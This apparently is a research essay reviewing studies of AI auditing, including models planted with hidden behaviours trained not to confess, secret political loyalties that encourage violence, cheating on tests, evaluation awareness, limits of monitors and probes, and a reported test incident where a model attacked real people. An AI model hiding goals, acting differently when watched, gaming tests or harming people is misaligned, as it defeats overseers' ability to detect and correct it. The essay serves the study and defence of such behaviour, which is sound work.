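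If audits work equally well on any algorithm, the prospect of an audit always leads the firm to invest in explainability. If audits work much better on explainable algorithms, and explainability does little to reduce the cost of compliance, the firm makes its algorithm more opaque than it would without audits. In the extreme case where audits can't detect anything in the algorithm as it stands, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator doesn't audit.

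Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can encourage or discourage them from investing in explainability. A regulator who sees an explainable algorithm may infer that the firm has probably complied and audit it less, which rewards the firm. She may also audit it more, because the audit is more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". It can make firms invest less in explainability when fines are small and explainability strongly improves audits without making compliance much cheaper. As remedies, they suggest a minimum standard of explainability or a binding commitment by the regulator not to single out explainable firms. They also expect that requiring firms to prove their innocence would strongly encourage explainability. The published version, *From black box to glass box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), also concludes that audits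 may encourage black-box algorithms.

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the regulator compares banning complex models with allowing them under the best summary she can get. If firms respond to the summary by making their models harder to summarise, this comparison overstates the case for allowing complex models.

### Language models

Much of the advice on choosing a report applies to language models. A developer trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a model's activations as fully as possible, so its list of features resembles an agnostic summary. A probe trained to detect one kind of misuse is closer to a targeted summary. The lending results give no reason to think the features that reconstruct the most will be the most useful for deciding whether to release the model. Gillis and colleagues also distinguish summaries, which describe a model's behaviour on a few variables, from stress tests,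 which examine its behaviour on a few chosen cases. Stress tests may be easier to carry out, and they suit language models better because a prompt has no natural list of variables. Here too, an overseer should choose the prompts on which she expects the model to depart from what she wants.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. It relies on a score that is a single number and on a known population of applicants, while users can ask a language model for almost anything. It also relies on the lender having reasons to leave the unreported part alone. A developer who trains a model until the reported measure looks good may also change its unreported behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about bias can treat her own algorithm as the party to be regulated. With a language model, she may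 not know the algorithm's objective in the sense the theorem needs, because she can't write down the f_L that training has produced.

A ban on all but fully transparent models would sacrifice nearly everything that makes language models useful, because no weighted sum of five variables can write software or hold a conversation. This makes the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality very large. Allowing complex models is then better even with a poor summary, unless the disagreement that the summary leaves out is larger still. For group differences in lending, five variables captured much of the disagreement, but nobody yet has a comparable list for a concern such as deception, so it is hard to say how much a summary would leave out.

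## Auditors given internal features: what they could learn and what they used

The regulator in the lending study used all the information in her summary. An auditor given a list of a language model's internal features first has to work out what they imply, and she may miss it. It therefore helps to measure how much she could learn from the features separately from how much they improve her decisions.

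### What an explanation can add

Suppose an auditor has a model's input x and its output ŷ, and a tool computes an explanation z from the two, such as a heatmap of the most influential words. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that z can't improve an ideal reasoner's decisions, because it adds no information to x and ŷ. Such explanations can therefore help only people who reason less than ideally.

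A list of SAE features doesn't help an ideal auditor who has the weights, but it can help one who sees only text, because activations can contain information about the model that its text doesn't reveal.

An explanation can help a person with limited reasoning ability. If she takes in the evidence imprecisely, a less detailed signal can leave her better informed because it is easier to read. If she holds the right beliefs but acts on them badly, an explanation can help her judge when to trust a prediction. But an auditor who doesn't know how features relate to flaws gains nothing from a list of features unless it includes the answer itself.

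Guo and colleagues define three values to separate these effects. Here R(s) is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees s, and R(∅) is the payoff of one who knows only the prior.

- The theoretic value, R(x) − R(∅), is the value of information in the evidence about each case. It is the same whichever explanation the auditor gets.
- The human-complementary value is R(x) − R(a), where a is the decision a person makes without the explanation. It is the part of the possible gain that her own judgement doesn't already capture.
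- The behavioural value is the change in her actual average payoff when she gets the explanation. Only an experiment can measure it.

They also calculate R(z) − R(∅), the value of the explanation on its own.

For example, suppose half of all models have a flaw and a correct verdict scores 1. An auditor who knows only the prior scores 0.5 on average. If an ideal reader of the evidence would be right 90% of the time, the theoretic value is 0.4. If the auditor's unaided verdicts are right 60% of the time for flawed and sound models alike, the complementary value is 0.3. If a list of features raises her accuracy to 64%, its behavioural value is 0.04, a tenth of the theoretic value.

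Two earlier experiments with people show how much these values can differ between tasks. In one, participants looked for fake hotel reviews, and heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps of ten random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit can't have come from information in the highlighting. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. Their unaided decisions already reflected nearly all the information the explanations could have provided. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

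### Was the model trained on toxic comments?

Guo and colleagues also ran a small audit. They trained one transformer on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor, a language model (Qwen3-14B) standing in for a person, had to decide whether that model's training had included toxic comments. In some conditions, the auditor also saw descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features for the text.

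The information in the features levelled off at three. From that point on, the features alone were worth about 96% of what an ideal reasoner could get from all the evidence. The auditor gained much less:

| Features shown | Gain in the auditor's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

An ideal reasoner would have learned almost nothing new from the fourth and fifth features. The auditor's accuracy still kept rising slightly, though the margins of error for neighbouring rows overlap. A reader with limited reasoning ability may benefit from repetition, in which case the shortest sufficient report isn't the best one for her.

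The experiment's design explains part of the gap between the features' value and the auditor's gain. The ideal reasoner's score is based on labelled examples that show which features go with which model. Qwen3-14B saw no such examples and had to guess from the feature descriptions. It had also written those descriptions, so any misunderstanding of a feature could carry over into its verdicts. In addition, only the prompt that listed the features told the auditor to act as a security analyst, so the features were not the only difference between the two conditions.

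The figure for the ideal reasoner is also less general than it looks, because the experiment used only two models. A feature can separate two models because of some accident of training that has nothing to do with toxic comments, and it would then be useless on a third. The experiment shows that an auditor can leave most of the available information unused, but it doesn't show how much a trained person would leave unused.

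### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, one quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The auditor's job is also harder, because she must identify the behaviour without knowing the list.

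They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers alone or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised confessions and produced models that were harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each model, for 11,648 runs in all.

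| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
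| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. These techniques are black-box, but they require more than an ordinary chat window because the auditor must control the raw text given to the model.

Five of the tools were white-box. Three of them were SAE features, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the model into guesses at the next word. The other two steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

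These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had the same training against confession but had learned from conversations. On KTO-trained models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Averaged over all 56 models, the five tools together made almost no difference, in large part because of honesty steering. The other four did about three points better than plain chat. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while SAE features and the logit lens added little.

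SAE features did make a large difference in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With two of the black-box tools that use a helper model, it succeeded in 15 of 16, so it could also find the behaviour without seeing the model's internals.

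The 58% for text completion, the best black-box tool, is also an average of very different results. The tool succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, possibly because it prompts them to reproduce those documents. On the models trained on conversations, it succeeded on only about 31%, calculated from the published rates. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had KTO training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, none with KTO training, which may also have inflated the results on the easier groups.

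An overseer deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often auditors raise false alarms about sound models, as well as how often they succeed. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms of this kind because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. An auditor who submits ten guesses also leaves the overseer with up to ten things to check.

### The tool-to-agent gap

The auditor's success rate fell by 13 points when it had the honesty-steering tool. The tool returned the model's ordinary answer beside the steered one, so the auditor had everything it would have had without the tool and could, in theory, have done at least as well. The loss must come from how the auditor reasoned or spent its effort.

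Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who already knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in such tests failed to help the agent. They call this difference the "tool-to-agent gap" and trace it to three causes.

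Auditors underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the auditor never used it. When an auditor could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The same techniques worked very well with a helper model, so most of the helper's contribution was to make sure they were used, and on varied prompts.

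Noisy output distracts auditors from better lines of inquiry. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor chased them. The summaries of automated test conversations came from Petri, an auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Auditors who read the summaries probed the model about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and half of them used those probes to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They missed some behaviours that auditors usually find with chat alone, such as a concern for animal welfare, which was identified in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but only 37 with the summaries.

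The remaining cause is that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who knows that the model cheats can see the connection at once, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This also happens with plain text. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, and auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

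This last cause makes the gap hard to interpret. A judge who knows the answer will find evidence in the output that no reasonable reader would have singled out, so the informed-judge test overstates what an auditor could have learned. Giving the auditor the list of 14 behaviours would show how much of the gap comes from having to invent a hypothesis rather than choose one.

### Better tools and stronger auditors

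One response is to build tools that state a hypothesis directly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on to the weights that makes all of them describe what they had learned. The add-on also works on models it was not trained on. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best white-box tool they tested. That is only one percentage point above the 58.0% that the current version of AuditBench reports for text completion, and using the add-on requires permission to modify the model.

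The add-on also reports behaviours that aren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of its answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that flaw. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities. On another model, which exploited dozens of errors in the system that scored it, the add-on described 16 of 52 trained habits but never named the goal behind them.

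*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards a closer match between the rebuilt activation and the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that in a test of destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. Nobody can check such a reading against the truth, and some descriptions contain plainly false details about the text the model was processing.

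The descriptions helped auditors find the root cause of one deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, even without access to its training data. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, quotes Anthropic as reporting success rates of under 3% without NLAs and 12% to 15% with them. That is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed in most trials.

A description from which software can rebuild the activation may still be useless to a person. If both copies of the model consistently used "cat" to mean "dog", the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate, but a person reading the description would draw the wrong conclusion. In Blackwell's terms, the information is still there for anyone who knows the code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. It also tests whether monitors could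 tell that a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but monitors who read the English descriptions recovered little of it. Training for longer doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) improved results on auditing tasks by using several layers and positions at once, but found that longer training made some of those results worse.

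Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor by current standards, but a stronger one might not make better use of the same tools. The best evidence for this comes from *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop the tools they tested. They studied odd behaviors that nobody had planted. For instance, the parameter names "max" and "min" misled Gemma-3-27B about the range of a function called randomNum. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

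They collected many such experiments and asked an auditor to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some auditors could also query activation oracles, NLAs or SAE features up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

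The auditors read the output and it changed their answers, but it misled them about as often as it helped. It usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never connected them. NLA descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the effective edits. This may explain why the tools do better on planted behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place, which doesn't work when the cause is in the prompt itself.

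Karvonen and colleagues can't say whether the missing connection is absent from the activations or whether the tools fail to extract it. They also had to forbid auditors from intervening on the model, since that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result the auditors were meant to predict. Their finding therefore concerns auditors who may read the internals but not change them.

### A bias that ordinary tests missed

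An auditor who is also allowed to change the internals can run tests that have no direct equivalent in text. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used such tests to look for gender and racial bias. They found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to gender. For each loan applicant, they removed the gender signal from the activations, then added it back in steps from fully masculine to fully feminine. The slope of the model's answer against the amount added measures how much the answer depends on gender.

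An ordinary black-box test changes the word "male" to "female" in the application. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly unbiased by that test, as its predictions of bad credit differed by 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a slope of 5.1 points per unit, and the model rated masculine applicants as worse risks.

Artificial changes to activations might produce effects that no real applicant would cause, so Cyberey and colleagues looked for the same bias in text. They left gender out of the applications and inserted first names. Names that belong only to men or only to women in US birth records produced a difference of 4.3 points, close to the steering result. Names that are at least 90% male or female produced a difference of only 1.3 points. So the bias also appears with ordinary text, but its size depends heavily on how strongly the names signal gender. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, steering revealed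 no more bias than the ordinary test.

Cyberey and colleagues' most striking figure is less secure. They asked Saul-7B, a legal model, to convict or acquit defendants based only on a sample of their speech, in either African American or mainstream white English. Swapping the dialect changed the conviction rate by about 3 points, while steering towards a Black identity gave a slope of nearly 20. But a steering direction derived from a different set of texts gave a slope of less than 5. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 15 points *less* often. They didn't run an equivalent of the first-name test here, so it isn't clear which of these numbers should matter to a court.

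The credit result shows that internals can reveal a dependence that a standard black-box test misses. Black-box access may still have been enough for the decision, because the test with first names found most of the bias and needs no internals. The internal test gave the auditor a reason to write a better black-box test.

This audit also avoided most of the causes of the tool-to-agent gap. The auditor knew in advance that she was looking for information about gender, and a fixed calculation turned the activations into one number. The probes that screen requests work the same way. On the evidence so far, internals are most dependable when someone has already chosen the question and software reads them. They help less, and less predictably, when an auditor has to read them to find out what to ask.

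### Reports that discourage further search

The auditors who read Petri's summaries probed less for themselves. Even a perfectly rational overseer can do this and make worse decisions as a result. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision-maker who receives a free report, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. The effort of searching is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty. They judge the outcome by the payoff of her final action, without subtracting her search effort, because other people bear the consequences of the action but not the effort.

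Their main example concerns a medical treatment, but it also applies to an overseer deciding whether to retrain a model. Not retraining is worth 0. Retraining is worth 3 if the model has a serious flaw, 1 if it has a minor one, and -3 if it is sound. The free report shows only whether the model has a serious flaw, and it is always right.

| | Serious flaw (probability 0.1) | Minor flaw (0.3) | Sound (0.6) |
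| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from retraining | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Models she retrains without the report | 86% | 44% | 1% |
| Models she retrains with the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without the report, she investigates mainly because a serious flaw would matter so much, and she also catches many minor flaws. Her average payoff is 0.364. With the report, she retrains only the models with serious flaws. Once she has ruled out a serious flaw, investigating further would lower her expected payoff, so she leaves every minor flaw in place. Her average payoff falls by about 18%, to 0.1 × 3 = 0.300.

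Her payoff after costs has risen from 0.120 to 0.300, because her search used to cost her 0.244 and now costs nothing. But the people who use the models with minor flaws are worse off.

Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for when a report can make her decisions worse. Let G(μ) be the average payoff of her final action if she starts from beliefs μ and then searches as much as is worthwhile for her. A report moves her from her prior to one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the prior. If G is convex, the average of G over those beliefs is at least G at the prior, so no report can make her decisions worse on average. If G isn't convex, some report with just two messages makes them worse for at least one prior.

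With only two states, G is always convex, whatever the payoffs. A report can then make the decision-maker search more or less, but it can't turn her search from one distinction to another, because there is only one. A free flag on a request that is either harmful or benign therefore can't make her decisions worse in this way. With three states, a free report can, as the retraining example shows. If the task is to name the true state and only a correct answer is rewarded, this harm requires at least four states. In their example of that kind, a report makes an unimportant category more likely, and the decision-maker shifts some of her attention to it from three important ones, for a loss of only 0.6%.

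Whenever some report would make an overseer's decisions worse than no report would, one can start from no report and add information step by step so that her decisions first get worse and then better. In the retraining example, a report that also separated minor flaws from sound models would raise her payoff to 0.6 without any search. Making a report easier to interpret can also worsen her decisions, because she may rely on an easy report when she would have ignored a difficult one and investigated for herself.

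This analysis assumes an overseer who reasons perfectly and stops searching only when more searching isn't worth the effort. The auditors in AuditBench had the same token budget with or without Petri's summaries, so saving effort doesn't explain why they probed less. In either case, a rule about what the overseer does after the report can recover the loss. If the overseer in the example had to carry out the same investigation after a "no" as she would have without the report, she would retrain every model with a serious flaw and still catch 44% of the minor flaws, for an average payoff of 0.41.

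## Releasing a model whose bad behaviour is rare in tests

An overseer can test a model for weeks and still learn little if the behaviour she fears rarely occurs on her test inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow. The car may pass every test and still be dangerous for a buyer who drives through snow on nearly every trip. The same problem arises when a language model's users write in ways that its testers rarely did. Srivastava calculates how wrong a risk estimate can be in such cases, and how many samples an evaluator with access to the model's internals would need.

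### Two models that pass the same tests

Triggers are the inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. They make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in deployment. Every answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and the average loss is L higher on triggers than on other inputs. The deployment risk is the average loss in deployment, so the bad behaviour adds δL to it.

The overseer draws m test inputs at random and sees only the model's outputs. Whatever method she uses to estimate the deployment risk, there is some model for which her estimate is wrong on average by at least

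(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

To prove this, Srivastava compares a safe model with one that is identical except that it behaves badly on triggers. The probability that m random tests include no trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When no trigger appears, both models give the same results, so the evaluator can't tell which one she has. Their risks differ by δL, so any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If both models are equally likely, her estimate is off by that much at least half of the time when no trigger appears, so her average error in those cases is at least δL/4. The larger of the two models' errors can't be smaller than their average, so at least one model produces an average error this large.

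Suppose that ε is one in a million, δ is 0.5 and L is 0.8, and the overseer runs 100,000 tests. She has a 90% chance of seeing no trigger, and the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.09 on her average error. Her actual error is larger, because an estimate between the two models' risks is partly wrong for both. After a clean set of tests, the best she can do is guess 0.19 above the safe model's risk, which gives her an average error of 0.19 whichever model she has.

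She would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. This rarity is a problem only because triggers are 500,000 times as common in real use as in her tests. If she could draw her tests from real use, ten would give her a 99.9% chance of seeing one.

An error in the estimate matters only if it leads her to a worse decision. Suppose that releasing the safe model gains 10, releasing the bad one loses 100, and withholding either gains 0. She should release if the probability that she has the bad model is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. If she starts at 5%, 100,000 clean tests lower that only to 4.5%, and she releases the model just as she would have without them. If she has the bad model, the tests still have a 9.5% chance of exposing it, so they are worth 0.05 × 0.095 × 100, or about 0.5. Knowing for certain which model she has would be worth 5. If she starts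 out unwilling to release, she changes her mind after clean tests only if her initial probability was between 9.1% and 10.0%.

An auditor can choose each test input based on earlier answers instead of testing at random. Srivastava's bound for this case is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.0000002 in the example. The proof scatters the triggers at random so that no strategy finds them faster than chance, but this also makes them as rare in use as in tests, so they add little to the risk. Srivastava gets a serious limit for this kind of auditor only by assuming that an adversary in the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret the auditor can't work out, which allows triggers to be common in use but impossible for her to find. Srivastava also notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

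### What access to the internals adds

Srivastava then considers an evaluator with a probe that reads the model's internals and classifies each input as a trigger or not. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it recognises, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a coin flip has γ = 0. To estimate the deployment risk to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have

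m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × log(12/η)

samples, where log is the natural logarithm. If γ is 0.9 and both r and η are 0.05, that is about 49,000 samples. The formula doesn't contain ε, so it no longer matters how rare the triggers are in tests. This looks like a strong argument for white-box access.

However, the theorem gives this evaluator m inputs from real use as well as m test inputs, while the black-box evaluator had none from real use. An evaluator with inputs from real use can ignore the internals, run the model on each input and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, this takes only log(2/η)/(2r²) samples, or about 740 with the same r and η. The probe method needs 66 times as many, and would need at least 36 times as many however good the probe was. The advantage in Srivastava's comparison therefore comes entirely from seeing real use rather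 than the internals.

The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose that triggers make up 10% of use, that the model always fails on them and never fails otherwise, and that the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The deployment risk is 0.1, but Srivastava's formulas give 0.012, even with unlimited data. They adjust the average losses for the probe's error rates but not for how common triggers are, so they don't account for the fact that half of the flagged inputs are false alarms. The stated number of samples is still enough to estimate the risk, but only because plain averaging needs fewer samples than that.

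Even with a corrected formula, the evaluator would have to know γ, the share of triggers the probe recognises. To measure it she needs some triggers, and if she has them she can give them to the model and watch what it does. She could instead measure the probe on other models with known flaws, but then she has to assume it works equally well on this one. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that, since its tools did much better on some groups of models than on others.

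The deployment risk depends on which inputs are triggers and how often users send them. The weights determine which inputs are triggers. The two models in Srivastava's proof have different weights even when their test results are identical, so an ideal reader of the weights could tell them apart at once. But how often users send triggers depends on the users, and nobody can calculate it from the model. Even the full internals are therefore not enough for a release decision that depends on this frequency.

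A limited release to real users can supply requests that trigger the bad behaviour. If half of all requests trigger it, a few dozen are enough, but if only one in a thousand does, it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Real users will then be the first to meet the bad behaviour, which may be acceptable for a chatbot that is rude in one dialect, but not for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

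### A secret loyalty and a flawed medical model

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the success of black-box audits can vary. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied language models that secretly favour one politician. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encourage the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants. In conversations that met both conditions, models of three sizes showed this behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it at most 1% of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician, and at most 2.5% when the user did not hold extreme views.

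The auditors used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer, and collected 30 answers with each. They found nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, when they knew that the hidden objective might be a secret loyalty, or when they knew which kind of user brings out the behaviour but not which politician benefits. Once they knew the politician, between 0% and 17% of answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the technique and the model. The five techniques together gave an auditor 150 answers from each model at each level of knowledge, so finding nothing in them makes a true rate above about 2% unlikely.

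The automated auditor Petri did no better until it was given the politician's identity. When it was also given the kind of user, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits. But Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri on the original models, which had no secret loyalty, and 70% of the audits of the smallest one produced answers that looked loyal. For a model of that size, such an answer would be evidence *against* a secret loyalty. It seems that an auditor given exactly what to look for can also elicit it from a model with no secret loyalty.

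A check of the training data did work. A language model rated random samples of training conversations for how concerning they were. It picked out the ones that taught the loyalty, though less precisely when they were a small share of the data. This check requires outside-the-box access, which neither queries nor weights provide. Lamerton and Roger compared black-box audits with checks on data, so their results don't show whether an auditor with access to the internals would have succeeded.

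*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that black-box auditing worked very well. Liu and Yang used data from a large stroke trial to build 8 models that predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies understated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations and request predictions, but could see nothing else. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws.

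It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, but they already knew which kinds to look for.

The main reason for the contrast with the secret loyalties is how often a random query encounters the flaw. The groups whose risk the models understated contained 6% to 13% of patients, so 50 random patients would almost always include at least one person from those groups. The jumps affected even more patients. An ordinary conversation, however, hardly ever combines a user's extreme views with one particular politician. In Srivastava's terms, ε was therefore large for the medical models and tiny for the secretly loyal ones.

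The medical auditor also had a list of 25 known variables for each patient, and it could change one at a time and see exactly how far the prediction moved. Nobody has such a list for everything a person might type to a chatbot, and a text answer rarely shows how close the model came to giving a different one. Liu and Yang also described to the auditor the three kinds of problem to look for, and they point out that their study doesn't show what it would find without that description. The loyalty auditors did poorly until they had a comparable hint, and even then they didn't do very well.

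Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks. Its description of each network then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only ask for predictions. Their earlier study with simulated networks had likewise found that the ability to calculate mattered, not access to the weights. But neither of the two networks whose weights it received had planted flaws, so the comparison shows how well the auditor could describe a network, not how well it could find a fault. The comparison is also weak evidence about rare triggers, because weights add least when an auditor can query every relevant kind of input, and an overseer would most want them when it can't.

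The medical audits produced many false alarms. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, so an overseer who rejected every model with a reported problem would reject nearly all the good ones. Of the problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15% were not in the model at all.

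She could do better by having a program check only the first problem on each list. That problem passed the check in at least 68 of 72 runs on models with a planted flaw and in 6 of 24 runs on models without one. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of a planted flaw by nearly four, which may or may not be enough to change her decision.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may treat the test itself as a reason to behave differently. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that is correlated with the test. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, and it could be as simple as the style of the prompts. Two explanations of a model's behaviour, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent under a test if

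P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible set of results D.

A model that behaves well in tests might behave well everywhere or only in tests. If both possibilities would produce the same results on the overseer's test, the test can't shift the odds between them. When bad behaviour has rare triggers, enough random tests will eventually include one, but repeating a test that the model always recognises adds no evidence. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this possibility with a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt stated that it was an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied it.

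The result holds whether or not the model intends to deceive. A model may behave differently in tests because the prompts are unusual and it handles unusual prompts badly, or because it pursues one goal when observed and another otherwise. Both causes can produce the same test results, though an overseer would probably respond to them very differently.

A model that recognises tests only some of the time raises the earlier problem again. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It then misbehaves in 0.5% of tests, and the overseer needs about 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If she doesn't know that the model recognises tests, she will also assume it misbehaves in 0.5% of ordinary tasks, a twentieth of the true rate.

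Some evidence suggests that current models change their behaviour in this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls "very tentative", that put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one setting, and peralice chose the wording because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The rate in real use may also differ from 34%, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those runs too.

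Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model's behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

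To correct for test awareness, an overseer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects it is being tested and how that suspicion changes its behaviour. She can't just assume that the model is always somewhat worse than it looks in tests.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic faced this problem with its next models and, in effect, chose both to deploy and to restrict, using safeguards to separate two groups of users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, released on 9 November 2026. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and pass verification.

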